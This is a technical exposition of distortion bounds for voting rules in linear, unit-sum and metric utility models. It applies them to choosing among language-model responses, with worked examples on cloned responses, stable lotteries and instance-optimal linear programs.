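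These bounds mean little when m is huge. With 1,000 sampled responses, m² is a million, so plurality guarantees only that the winner has at least a millionth of the best achievable welfare. If the options are all 10^470 possible strings of a hundred word pieces, even √m is 10^235. The unit-sum assumption also makes less sense with so many options. A voter who is equally happy with 500 of 1,000 responses can value each at only 0.002, while a voter who accepts just one can value it at 1.

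### The linear model and its assumptions

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik replace m with d, the number of entries in each vector. Options and voters are both vectors of d non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and a voter v values an option c at the inner product v · c, which lies between 0 and 1. Every voter's vector must also lie in the *cone* of the options, meaning that it is a non-negative combination of the options' vectors.

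The unit-sum model is the special case with exactly d options, one at each *corner*. The corners are the vectors e_i, which have a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. A voter's utility for option i is then the i-th entry of their vector, so their utilities sum to 1.

Each assumption rules out a case in which the ratio would be meaningless or infinite. Non-negative entries keep welfare from being negative, and the fixed sum keeps voters or options with long vectors from dominating it. Suppose 99 voters are at (1, 0), one is at (0, 1), and the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1000). The second option has higher welfare, 1,000 to 99. Shortening it to (0, 1) would reduce its welfare to 1, below the first option's 99, without changing any of the 100 rankings.

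The cone assumption excludes voters who care almost entirely about features that no option has. Suppose the options are e₁ and e₂ in three dimensions, with 99 voters at (0.001, 0, 0.999) and one at (0, 1, 0). Plurality picks e₁, which has a total welfare of 0.099, although e₂ has 1. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller number makes the ratio of e₂'s welfare to e₁'s as large as we like.

The cone assumption is hard to satisfy when there are more dimensions than options. Five statements in a 768-dimensional embedding span at most five dimensions, so almost every possible voter vector lies outside their cone. The guarantees that follow are more plausible for a large set of varied options whose vectors have few dimensions.

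### Every voter has an option worth at least 1/d

The proofs for plurality and random dictatorship rest on a short lemma. Since v lies in the cone of the options, it is a combination of their vectors with non-negative weights β₁, …, β_m. All the vectors have entries that sum to 1, so the weights must also sum to 1, and v is a weighted average of the options. Taking the inner product of each side with v gives

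β₁(v · c₁) + … + β_m(v · c_m) = v · v

The left side is a weighted average of the voter's utilities, so the voter's favourite is worth at least v · v. This is the sum of the squares of d numbers that add up to 1, which is smallest when each number is 1/d. The sum is then d · (1/d²) = 1/d, so every voter values their favourite at 1/d or more.

The unit-sum model gives the weaker bound of 1/m when m is larger than d, because each voter must divide a fixed total among all the options. The linear model has no fixed total, so adding options does not make a voter's favourite less valuable.

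### Why a clone leaves bounds in d unchanged

Suppose a voter ranks A above B, and the developer adds an exact copy of A, called A′, which the voter ranks between the two. In the unit-sum model, the three utilities must then sum to 1. The model allows this voter to value A at 1 and A′ at 0, although they are the same text.

In the linear model, the comparison of A with A′ requires (c_A − c_A′) · v ≥ 0, which always holds because the two vectors are equal. Comparing A′ with B adds the same constraint as comparing A with B. The set of voter vectors that fit the ranking is therefore unchanged, and so are the possible utilities of A and B. Each added copy weakens a guarantee expressed in m but does not affect one expressed in d.

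An exact copy of an option may leave the guarantee unaffected, but it can still change which option a particular rule picks. If A′ instead differs slightly from A, the comparison between them restricts v, however small the difference, because only the direction of the difference matters. If a voter orders two paraphrases arbitrarily, the model therefore treats that ordering as firm evidence about their values.

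### Plurality splits its votes among clones

In the linear model, plurality's winner gets at least n/m first-place votes, and always at least one. By the lemma, each vote adds at least 1/d to the winner's welfare. The best option's welfare is at most n, so the distortion is at most min(m, n) · d.

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik state that this bound is also of the right order, so plurality's distortion grows with the number of options and voters. The example in their preprint does not appear to prove this. It relies on an option whose entries all equal 1/d, which every voter values at 1/d. That option has a welfare of n/d, so electing it gives a distortion of at most d.

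A different example does support the claim. Let d = 5, and let the options be 16 copies of e₁ together with e₂, e₃, e₄ and e₅. Of 100 voters, 93 have the vector e₁ and divide their first-place votes as evenly as possible among the 16 copies, so no copy gets more than six. The other seven voters have the vector (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). They are indifferent between all the options and happen to rank e₂ first.

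Plurality elects e₂ with seven votes. Its welfare is 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, while each copy of e₁ has 93 + 1.4 = 94.4, about 67 times as much. The upper bound for this case is 20 × 5 = 100. With k copies and enough voters, the ratio approaches k·d, so it grows without limit as k increases, even with d fixed at 5.

Here 93 percent of the voters want exactly the same thing, but they lose to the other 7 percent, who are indifferent. With only one copy of e₁, the majority would have won by 93 votes to 7. A language model could easily produce this situation by wording the same answer in 16 ways.

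### Random dictatorship and the harmonic rule

*Random dictatorship* picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite. In the example with 16 copies, it picks a copy of e₁ 93 percent of the time, and it doesn't matter which copy. Its expected welfare is 87.9, so the ratio is only 1.07.

The weakness of random dictatorship is that it never picks a compromise that no voter ranks first. In one example, there is an option at each of the d corners, and the voters form d − 1 equal groups. Group i values e_i and e_d at almost exactly ½ each, with a slight preference for e_i. Everyone gets about ½ from e_d, but nobody ranks it first, so the rule never picks it. Any option the rule picks is worth ½ to only one group, so the distortion is about d − 1.

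Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik prove that the distortion is at least of order d and at most of order d³. An older result raises the lower bound. In *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) list random dictatorship's unit-sum distortion as order m^1.5. Since the unit-sum model is the linear model with m = d, random dictatorship's distortion in the linear model must be at least of order d^1.5.

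One way to reach this order is to have a fraction 1/√d of the voters value a shared compromise and a personal favourite at ½ each. Every other voter spreads their utility evenly over their favourite and about d/3 options that nobody ranks first. Each group's favourites cover about a third of the options, with no overlap between the groups. Random dictatorship then usually picks an option that few people value, and they value it only slightly. With d = 10,000, the ratio is about 48,000, compared with 9,999 in the simpler example.

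The upper bound of order d³ starts from the lemma. If a voter's favourite is worth at least 1/d, at least one of the d products that add up to this utility must be 1/d² or more. The proof groups the voters by the position of that product. For any two voters in the same group, the one who puts more weight on the shared position gets at least 1/d² from the other's favourite, because it gives them at least as much at that position as it gives the other voter. There are at most d groups, so a random voter and a random dictator share a group with probability at least 1/d. The expected welfare is therefore at least n/(2d³).

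The harmonic rule is much better than random dictatorship in the unit-sum model, but its distortion has no bound in terms of d in the linear model. Suppose d = 2, every voter is at (1, 0), one option is at (1, 0), and the other m − 1 options are at (0, 1). All the voters agree, but the worthless options still get points for second, third and later places. They also get most of the half of the probability that the rule spreads evenly over all options. The distortion is about 15 with 1,000 options and 29 with a million.

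This growth is slow. On any profile, the harmonic rule is worse than random dictatorship by at most a factor of 2H_m, because it gives each option at least 1/(2H_m) of the probability that random dictatorship does. (The paper gives the factor as log m + 1, which is too small for the rule as defined there. With 1,000 options that factor would be 7.9, but the example reaches 15.) Still, a developer who expects many near-identical bad responses would do better with random dictatorship.

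### Limits on every rule in the linear model

The linear model includes the unit-sum model, so that model's lower bounds also apply to it, with d in place of m. Every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order d², and every randomised rule at least order √d. The examples with favourites and second choices carry over once each option is placed at its own corner. The same limits hold when a rule is given the options' vectors, because the missing information in these examples is about the voters. Rules designed to use those vectors can get much closer to the limits than plurality does.

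These numbers depend on how the vectors are scaled. If every vector must have length 1 instead of entries that sum to 1, an indifferent voter values each corner at 1/√d instead of 1/d. Indifferent voters then contribute more to every option, and the lower bounds that Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik prove for this case fall to order d^1.5 for deterministic rules and d^0.25 for randomised ones.

Replacing m with d improves the bounds when there are many responses and their vectors have few entries. With d = 10, the best randomised rule could have a small distortion however many responses the model generates. But a typical text embedding has 768 entries, and the example with favourites and second choices then gives every deterministic rule a distortion of at least 147,000. A guarantee that weak would not help anyone choose a rule. Randomised rules could still have a useful guarantee, since √768 is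 only about 28.

### Distances instead of utilities

Voting rules have much stronger guarantees in a related model called *metric distortion*. Voters and options are points in a space, and each voter prefers closer options. The goal is to choose the winner that minimises the total distance to the voters, using only their rankings. The distances must satisfy the *triangle inequality*, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

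This restriction limits how badly a majority can choose. Suppose at least half of n voters prefer a to b, and the distance between a and b is d. Each voter who prefers a is at least d/2 from b, since otherwise a would be further away than b. The total distance from all voters to b is therefore at least nd/4. Choosing a instead adds at most d for each of the remaining voters, or nd/2 in all, which is at most twice the total distance to b. The total distance to a is thus at most three times the total distance to b.

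The factor of 3 is also the best that a deterministic rule can guarantee. If half the voters are midway between a and b and the other half are exactly at b, a rule that picks a chooses an option whose total distance from the voters is three times that of b. Anshelevich and colleagues recount that researchers first showed that Copeland achieves 5, then in 2020 found a rule that always achieves 3. For randomised rules, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, narrowed the best possible factor to between 2.11264 and 2.1248.

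RLHF usually collects pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a deterministic rule uses only the share of voters who prefer each option in every pair, the best factor it can guarantee is between 3.1128 and 3.9312. So in the metric model, collecting only pairwise comparisons loses little.

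A rule that does well in one model may do badly in another. In the table, expressions in m, n or d leave out constant factors:

| Rule | Unit-sum distortion | Linear distortion | Metric distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | m² | min(m, n) · d | m |
| Borda | unbounded | unbounded | grows with m |
| Copeland | unbounded | unbounded | 5 |
| Random dictatorship | m^1.5 | between d^1.5 and d³ | just under 3 |
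| Harmonic rule | √(m log m) | unbounded in d | unbounded |
| Best deterministic rule | m² | at least d² | 3 |
| Best randomised rule | √m | at least √d | between 2.113 and 2.125 |

It might seem that the metric bounds could be carried over to the linear model. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik note that if we define a voter's cost for an option as 1 − v · c, these costs do satisfy the triangle inequality. An option's total cost is then n minus its welfare. If W* is the best achievable welfare, a rule that guarantees at most three times the lowest total cost therefore guarantees

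W(winner) ≥ 3W* − 2n

When the best option has an average utility of 0.9 per voter, the winner must have at least 0.7. When the best average is two thirds or less, the right side is zero or negative, so the winner could have zero welfare. In the example with three voters, A has a total cost of 2 and B has 3. Copeland chooses B, which has only 1.5 times A's cost but zero welfare.

Average utilities above two thirds are also rare in the linear model. An inner product of 0.9 requires the voter and the option to have at least 0.9 in the same entry. When preferences are spread over many features, utilities are small, so all total costs are close to n and almost any choice looks nearly optimal by this measure.

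The metric bounds do not apply directly to the distance utilities that Blair and colleagues fitted to votes either, because those use squared distances, which violate the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

A developer who is unsure whether distances or utilities describe people better can use a rule with guarantees under both models. Gkatzelis and colleagues constructed a deterministic rule, *Pruned Plurality Veto*, with a constant metric distortion and a unit-sum distortion of order m², the best possible order in each. They also found a randomised rule that does the same up to a logarithmic factor. But the welfare guarantees of both rules depend on m, so they weaken as the developer samples more responses.

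## Voting rules that use the positions of the options

In the example with 16 copies, a 93 percent majority lost under plurality because its votes were split among identical options. A rule that takes the options' vectors as input can avoid this. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik propose three such rules, and a fourth that needs only d, the number of entries in each vector. Except where noted, the guarantees below assume that every vector has non-negative entries that sum to 1, and that every voter's vector is a weighted average of the options' vectors.

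### Maximum coordinate plurality

*Maximum coordinate plurality* uses the options' vectors and the voters' rankings. For each of the d coordinates, it keeps one option with the highest value in that coordinate. It then discards every option that was not kept for any coordinate, which leaves at most d options. Each voter's vote goes to the remaining option they rank highest, and the option with the most votes wins.

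In the example with 16 copies, all the copies tie on the first coordinate, so the rule keeps one of them, along with e₂, e₃, e₄ and e₅. The majority no longer splits its vote, and e₁ beats e₂ by 93 votes to 7.

The distortion of this rule is at most d³:

1. The d entries of a voter's vector v sum to 1, so at least one of them, say entry i, is 1/d or more.
2. Since v is a weighted average of the options, some option has an i-th entry at least as large as v's. The option that the rule keeps for coordinate i therefore also has 1/d or more there.
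3. Multiplying the two entries shows that the voter values this option at 1/d² or more. The voter's favourite among the remaining options is worth at least as much.
4. The winner gets at least n/d of the n votes, so its welfare is at least n/d³. No option can have welfare above n.

The order of this bound cannot be improved. To illustrate, let d = 22, and suppose ten groups of nine voters each put just over half their weight on their group's own coordinate and the rest on a coordinate that all 90 voters share. For each of these 11 coordinates, there is an option that puts all its weight on it. Ten more voters spread their weight evenly over ten other coordinates, and one option matches their vector exactly, with 0.1 in each position. But each of those ten coordinates also has an option with slightly more than 0.1 there and the rest of its weight on the last coordinate, where no voter puts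 any weight.

The rule keeps these ten lopsided options and discards the exact match. If all ten voters choose the same lopsided option, it wins with ten votes against nine for each of the other groups' favourites. Each of the ten voters values it at about 0.01, so its welfare is about 0.1. The corner that the 90 voters share has a welfare of about 45, about 450 times as much. In larger versions of the example, the ratio grows like d³/16.

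The rule also tends to discard compromises. It never elects the middle film of the three at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). With the four voters from that example, either of the other films could provide only a third of the highest achievable welfare, while the middle film always provides at least two thirds.

### The uniform projection rule

The *uniform projection rule* ignores the votes and uses only the options' vectors. It picks at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average vector x of the option it picks is as close as possible to the uniform vector (1/d, …, 1/d). It measures closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

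KL = sum over i of (1/d) · ln((1/d) / x_i)

Only the x_i can vary, so minimising this is the same as maximising the sum of ln x_i, or the product of the x_i. This product is large when no x_i is close to zero.

The rule gives every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d, even though it knows nothing about them. To see why, take any voter v. Since v is a weighted average of the options, the rule could have moved x a small step towards v. The step would change the sum of logarithms in proportion to

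sum over i of (v_i − x_i) / x_i

This cannot be positive, because x has the largest possible sum. Therefore the sum of v_i/x_i is at most d. (If some coordinate is zero for every option, we drop it first.) The entries of v sum to 1, so the sum of v_i/x_i is a weighted average of the numbers 1/x_i. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average multiplied by the average of the x_i with the same weights is at least 1. The average of the x_i is v · x, so v · x is at least 1/d. No voter values any option above 1, so the rule's distortion is at most d.

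Suppose the only options are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The products of their entries are 0.09 and 0.24, and any mixture of the two has a product below 0.24, so the rule picks (0.6, 0.4) with certainty. Possible voters range from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). The voters at these two ends value the chosen option at 0.58 and 0.52, both above ½, as the proof requires. But they value the other option at 0.82 and 0.58, and everyone between them also prefers it, so the rule picks the option that every voter ranks last.

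Despite this flaw, the uniform projection rule is a useful replacement for picking an option uniformly at random, as the harmonic rule does half the time. If one option is at (1, 0) and 999 are at (0, 1), a uniform choice picks the option at (1, 0) with probability 1/1000, while the uniform projection rule picks it half the time, however many copies of the other option are added.

### A deterministic rule with distortion d²

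Every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order d², while maximum coordinate plurality guarantees only an upper bound of order d³. The slides for the AAAI talk list this gap as an open problem. Combining two results from the paper closes the gap, although the paper does not combine them.

The vectors have a fixed sum, so they lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, some mixture of at most d options therefore has the average vector x of the uniform projection. The rule runs plurality among only those options. Every voter gets at least 1/d on average from the mixture, so their favourite among these options is worth at least 1/d to them. The winner gets at least n/d votes from people who each value it at 1/d or more, so its welfare is at least n/d² and the distortion is at most d².

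In the example with d = 22, this rule has to keep the option that matches the ten voters exactly, because the lopsided options would put too much weight on the last coordinate. The ten voters then elect that option, raising welfare from 0.1 to 1. This is still only 1/45 of the best achievable welfare, but no deterministic rule can avoid large losses on every profile.

### Stable lotteries

Randomised rules can do much better, and the best ones use a tool from the theory of committee elections. A *committee* is a set of k options. A voter objects to a committee in favour of option a if they rank a above every member. The committee is *stable* if, for every option a, fewer than n/k of the n voters object in favour of a. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) explains the threshold in terms of money. If each voter has one dollar and a seat costs n/k dollars,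 a group of objectors can buy a seat for a only if it has at least n/k members.

Some profiles have no stable committee. In one of their examples, six voters choose three of six options:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| 2 | b, c, a, d, e, f |
| 3 | c, a, b, d, e, f |
| 4 | d, e, f, a, b, c |
| 5 | e, f, d, a, b, c |
| 6 | f, d, e, a, b, c |

Any committee of three has at most one member from one of the two sides, {a, b, c} or {d, e, f}. If a is the only member from its side, voters 2 and 3 both object in favour of c. Two objectors are enough to make the committee unstable, because the threshold is 6/3 = 2. The same argument applies to every other committee.

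A *stable lottery* chooses a committee at random so that, for every option, the expected number of objectors is below n/k. In the example, we can toss a coin to decide which side gets two seats, then fill the seats on each side at random. If the side with a, b and c gets two seats, the expected number of objectors in favour of c is ⅓, because only voter 3 objects, and only when c is left out. If that side gets one seat, there are two objectors when a fills it, one when b does and none when c does, for an average of 1. Averaging the two cases gives ⅔, well below the limit of 2, and by symmetry the same holds for every option.

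Cheng and colleagues proved that a stable lottery always exists. Ebadian and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof, which uses a game where one player chooses how to draw the committee and an opponent chooses how to draw a rival option. If we know the opponent's probabilities, we can draw the k members independently from the same probabilities. The rival is then one of k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so a given voter strictly prefers it to the other k with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The expected number of objectors is therefore at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k. Since we have a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a single lottery that works against all of them.

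A computer can find a stable lottery in a reasonable time. According to Cheng and colleagues, the average number of questions per voter needed to find one falls towards zero as the number of voters grows, which would suit annotators who cannot rank hundreds of responses.

### The linear stable lottery rule

Ebadian and colleagues' rule, which has distortion of order √m, combines a stable lottery with a uniform choice among all m options. The *linear stable lottery rule* replaces the uniform choice with the uniform projection rule. Half the time, it draws a committee of √d options from a stable lottery and returns a random member. Otherwise, it uses the uniform projection rule.

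Its distortion is at most 2√d (taking √d to be a whole number). Let a be the option with the highest welfare, W(a), and consider one committee. A voter who does not object in favour of a likes some member at least as much as a. A voter who does object may get nothing from the committee, but loses at most 1, because no utility exceeds 1. Adding up over all voters,

total welfare of the committee's members ≥ W(a) − number of objectors

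The expected number of objectors is below n/√d. If L is the expected welfare of a random member, then

√d · L ≥ W(a) − n/√d

Let P be the expected welfare from the uniform projection. Every voter gets at least 1/d from it, so P ≥ n/d, and therefore n/√d ≤ √d · P. Substituting this gives

√d · (L + P) ≥ W(a)

The rule's expected welfare is (L + P)/2, which is at least W(a)/(2√d).

The two halves protect against different failures. The following table shows what the proof guarantees with 1,000 voters and d = 100, when committees have ten members:

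| Welfare of the best option | Committee draw | Uniform projection | Whole rule | Ratio of best to whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 500 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The committee draw supplies most of the welfare when nearly everyone likes the same option, a case in which the uniform projection alone could be 100 times worse than the best option. When no option is widely liked, the committee draw may supply no welfare. For example, suppose there are 100 options at the corners and 50 groups of 20 voters. Each group has a different favourite and values nothing else, and all the voters rank the same worthless option second. A committee of that option and nine others that nobody ranks first is stable, because at most 20 voters object in favour of any option and the limit is 100, but every member has zero welfare. The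 uniform projection picks each corner with equal probability here, so its expected welfare is 10, half that of the best option.

A developer might dislike a rule that ignores the votes half the time, but larger committees allow the rule to ignore them less often. With committees of 3√d members and a 10 percent chance of using the projection, the same proof gives a distortion of at most 3.33√d. Ebadian and colleagues also note that a rule can move probability from an option to one that every voter prefers without increasing its distortion. This change would fix the example with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4).

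The rule could also use one fixed committee instead of a lottery over committees, so a developer could publish the shortlist before drawing the winner. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) proves that an approximately stable committee always exists, and Ebadian and colleagues give its limit on objectors as 16n/k instead of n/k. With 4√d members, the proof above then gives a distortion of at most 8√d.

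### The pure stable lottery rule

Finding a stable lottery requires only rankings, so the linear stable lottery rule uses the vectors only in its projection half. The *pure stable lottery rule* omits that half, so it requires d but not the vectors. It draws a committee of 2d options, larger than the linear rule's, from a stable lottery and returns a random member. If there are 2d options or fewer, it can pick one of them at random instead.

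The proof still uses the uniform projection, although nobody has to compute it. Some mixture of options has an expected welfare of at least n/d, so the best option, a, has W(a) ≥ n/d. With committees of 2d members, the expected number of objectors is below n/(2d), which is at most half of W(a). The members' total welfare is then at least W(a)/2 on average. A member picked at random therefore has an expected welfare of at least W(a)/(4d), so the distortion is at most 4d.

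For committees of k members, this argument bounds the distortion by k²/(k − d), which is smallest, at 4d, when k = 2d. If a developer overestimates d by a factor of two, the bound rises only to 5.33d, but if they underestimate it by the same factor, there is no bound. It is therefore safer to guess high when the true number of relevant features is uncertain.

Random dictatorship could also replace the projection, since it needs no vectors either. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik note that the distortion would then be of order d^1.5, which is worse than that of the pure stable lottery rule.

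### Sum or length

Text embeddings usually have length 1 instead of entries that sum to 1. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik adapt their rules to this case, still assuming non-negative entries and voters in the cone of the options. Their table of bounds, without constant factors, looks like this, with the state of each gap added:

| Vectors scaled by | Option vectors | Kind of rule | Lower bound for every rule | Best guarantee | Gap |
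|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Known | Randomised | √d | √d | None |
| Sum | Known | Deterministic | d² | d³ | Closed at d² by plurality among the projection's options |
| Sum | Unknown | Randomised | √d | d | Open |
| Sum | Unknown | Deterministic | d² | None | Open |
| Length | Known | Randomised | d^0.25 | √d | Closed at √d by the example below |
| Length | Known | Deterministic | d^1.5 | d² | Open |
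| Length | Unknown | Randomised | d^0.25 | d | Open, between √d and d |
| Length | Unknown | Deterministic | d^1.5 | None | Open |

The lower bound of d^0.25 on the distortion of randomised rules can be raised to order √d, which the linear stable lottery rule achieves. The proof uses an example from Ebadian and colleagues for voters who approve or disapprove of each option, which applies with almost no change to vectors of length 1. Suppose there are 110 options, each with its own dimension, so that d = 110. Each of 100 voters ranks a different option first. The voters form ten groups of ten, and each group has its own shared second choice. Any rule must give at least one of these ten shared options a probability of 10 percent or less. The ten voters in that group may value it about as much as their favourite, with 0.71 on each, while the other 90 value only their own favourites. The shared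 option then has a welfare of 7.1, and every other option has at most 1. The rule's expected welfare is therefore at most 1.6, and its distortion is at least 4.4. With n voters in √n groups, this ratio grows in proportion to √n. Since d is only slightly larger than n, the distortion is at least of order √d.

No paper published since October 2025 appears to fill the other gaps. Recent work on stable lotteries has mostly concerned the metric model. For example, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses new results on stable lotteries to build a rule that picks at random from a list of fixed size. The rule's distortion is below 3, the best a deterministic rule can guarantee.

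### The value of knowing the vectors

The table below gives the guarantees for three values of d when each vector's entries sum to 1. The first column of guarantees accounts for rounding √d to a whole number.

| d | Linear stable lottery rule (vectors known) | Pure stable lottery rule (only d known) | Plurality among the projection's options (vectors known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 40 | 100 |
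| 100 | 20 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 768 | 56 | 3,072 | 589,824 |

With 768 dimensions, knowing the vectors improves the distortion guarantee for randomised rules by a factor of 55. Some of that advantage might disappear if someone finds a better randomised rule that doesn't use the vectors, since the best possible distortion for such rules could be anywhere between √d and d, where d is the number of dimensions.

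The vectors may matter more to a developer who wants a deterministic rule. Nobody has found a deterministic rule that bounds distortion in terms of d alone without using the vectors, and Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik leave open whether one can exist. This is hard because a rule without vectors cannot directly distinguish 16 copies of one answer from 16 different answers.

Rules that use the vectors also differ in how much they depend on the vectors' accuracy. Maximum coordinate plurality can discard the best option because of one wrong entry. In the linear stable lottery rule, inaccurate vectors affect only the projection half. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the best option's average utility per voter is at least 2/√d (0.2 for d = 100), the committee draw alone still keeps the rule's distortion below 4√d. The linear stable lottery rule is therefore safer than maximum coordinate plurality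 for text embeddings, which can place opposite opinions close together.

Knowing the options' vectors can help far more when the options are numerous and varied. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison from each voter can then be enough to find an option with the highest welfare. The method treats the electorate as an unknown distribution of voter vectors and uses the comparisons to estimate its average, which is all the information about voters needed to calculate welfare. This cannot work when the only options are the d corners, because even complete rankings then leave a distortion of order √d. A language model can generate responses at many other points in the space, so a developer could learn more about the average voter by choosing which responses to compare.

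## Computing the best choice for a given set of votes

The guarantees for the linear stable lottery rule and its relatives have to hold for every profile, including very contrived ones. A developer who has already collected the rankings knows the profile, and so only has to guard against the utilities that are consistent with it. An *instance-optimal rule* is an algorithm that returns the choice with the smallest instance distortion for a given profile.

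Boutilier and colleagues proposed an instance-optimal rule for unit-sum utilities, where each voter's utilities sum to 1. This rule achieves the lowest possible distortion on each profile. They had already found randomised rules that guarantee distortion close to order √m on every profile, but those rules may not achieve the much lower distortion that many profiles allow. Because the instance-optimal rule does at least as well as any other rule on each profile, its worst case is also at least as good. In 2015 nobody knew whether that worst case was of order √m. The first rule with distortion of order √m appeared in 2022, which showed that the instance-optimal rule's worst case is also of order √m.

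The same reasoning works when voters and options are points in a metric space. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) defines instance-optimal rules for that model and conjectures that the deterministic one never has a distortion above 3. This follows from the existence of a rule, discovered in 2020, that never has a distortion above 3.

### What the rankings guarantee without vectors

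Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank three options a, c, b and the other 40 rank them b, c, a. Option a has a majority of first-place votes, and c is everyone's second choice.

For deterministic rules under unit-sum utilities, Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, give a formula that needs no optimisation software. Take an option x and a rival y, and let S be the sum of 1/(position of y) over all voters who prefer y to x. The instance distortion of x is

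1 + m · (largest S over all rivals) / (number of voters who rank x first)

In the worst case, voters who rank x first value all m options equally. Voters who prefer y to x divide their utility equally between y and the options they rank above it, leaving nothing for x. The remaining voters value only their favourite.

The strongest rival to a is b, with S = 40, so the instance distortion of a is 1 + 3 · 40/60 = 3. The instance distortion of b is 1 + 3 · 60/40 = 5.5. That of c is infinite, because nobody ranks c first and all 100 voters might value it at zero. The deterministic instance-optimal rule therefore elects a, the majority's choice.

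Some of the researchers behind this formula also helped to build RoboVote, a not-for-profit website launched in November 2016, where groups can vote on everyday questions such as which film to watch. To pick a single winner, the site uses the results of Boutilier and colleagues. To pick several, it minimises *regret*, which is the difference between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the choice, whereas distortion is their ratio. Caragiannis and colleagues chose deterministic rules for RoboVote because they think lotteries work best when a group draws from them repeatedly, or when the voters understand them well or do not mind the outcome.

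Each result comes with a guarantee for that particular vote. In one example, RoboVote guarantees that the winners' total value is within 0.2 of the maximum, on a scale where all voters' values for all options add up to 1. It also reports that no other set of winners has a better guarantee. A developer could publish a similar statement about a choice between model responses.

In simulations with eight voters and ten options, Caragiannis and colleagues found that the regret-minimising rule did better on average than the distortion-minimising one, even when they measured distortion. This may be because the distortion formula divides by the number of first places, which rules out every option that nobody ranks first, however well liked it is. Regret instead divides the largest S by the number of voters. Choosing a set of winners is harder than choosing one. They proved that it is NP-hard for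 both measures, so probably no algorithm is fast on every large input.

### A smaller program for lotteries

Finding the best lottery is harder because its expected welfare contains products of two unknowns, the probabilities and the worst-case utilities. A *linear program*, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, cannot contain such products. Boutilier and colleagues avoided them with *duality*, a standard technique that replaces the search for the worst utilities with constraints that guarantee none are worse than a stated limit. Their program has on the order of nm² variables and constraints.

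*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) reduces both numbers to order nm. With 100 voters and 1,000 options, that is about 100,000 instead of 100 million. The paper shows that in the worst case, each voter values their top r options at 1/r each and the rest at zero, where r can differ between voters. All unit-sum utilities that fit a ranking are weighted averages of these m patterns. For any given rival and distortion, each voter's contribution to the comparison is linear in their utilities, so one of the patterns must be the worst.

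They also remove the remaining product. If D is the distortion and p_a the probability of choosing a, they use P_a = D · p_a as the variable. The variables for all options then add up to D, which the program minimises. For the 100 voters, the constraints that determine the answer are

rival a: 60(1 − P_a) + 40(1 − P_a − P_b − P_c)/3 ≤ 0

rival b: 40(1 − P_b) + 60(1 − P_a − P_b − P_c)/3 ≤ 0

rival c: 60(1 − P_a − P_c)/2 + 40(1 − P_b − P_c)/2 ≤ 0

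The solution is P_a = 0.84, P_b = 0.64 and P_c = 0.24, which add up to a distortion of 1.72. Dividing by 1.72 gives probabilities of 49, 37 and 14 percent. Option c receives some probability because every voter might value their second choice as much as their first, even though choosing c outright has no guarantee.

A developer who only needs the instance distortion of a choice already made can use an algorithm by Ebadian and colleagues that avoids linear programming and takes time of order nm log(nm).

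### The region of possible average voters

Now suppose the options have the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.4). Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik use such vectors to narrow down the possible utilities. As before, F_j is the set of voter vectors that fit voter j's ranking, and each comparison in the ranking gives one linear inequality.

If a voter's vector is (x, 1 − x), the utilities are x for a, 1 − x for b and 0.4 + 0.2x for c. The voter prefers a to c and c to b when x is above 0.5. The 60 voters who rank a first therefore have x between 0.5 and 1, and the other 40 have x between 0 and 0.5.

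Vectors with two entries that sum to 1 allow only two rankings of distinct options without ties, each the reverse of the other.

The algorithm does not have to work out what each voter wants, because welfare depends only on the average voter vector v̄:

W(c) = v₁ · c + … + v_n · c = n(v̄ · c)

The region F of possible average voters contains every average we can form by taking one vector from each F_j. In the example, the lowest possible average of x is (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0)/100 = 0.3, and the highest is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5)/100 = 0.8.

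### Checking each pair of options

To find the instance distortion of an option c, the deterministic algorithm compares it with each rival c′. It looks for the largest β between 0 and 1 such that c always has at least β times the welfare of c′. For a proposed β, it solves the linear program

minimise (c − βc′) · v̄ over all v̄ in F

If the minimum is zero or more, β is safe. If it is negative, the solution is an average voter for whom c falls short.

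The algorithm finds the largest safe β by *binary search*, which halves the interval containing it at each step. When a is compared with b, the expression at β = 0.5 is x − 0.5(1 − x), which equals −0.05 at x = 0.3, so 0.5 is too high. At β = 0.25 the minimum is 0.125, so 0.25 is safe and the search moves up to 0.375, which is also safe, and then to 0.4375, which is not. It converges on 3/7, so b can have at most 7/3, or about 2.33, times the welfare of a.

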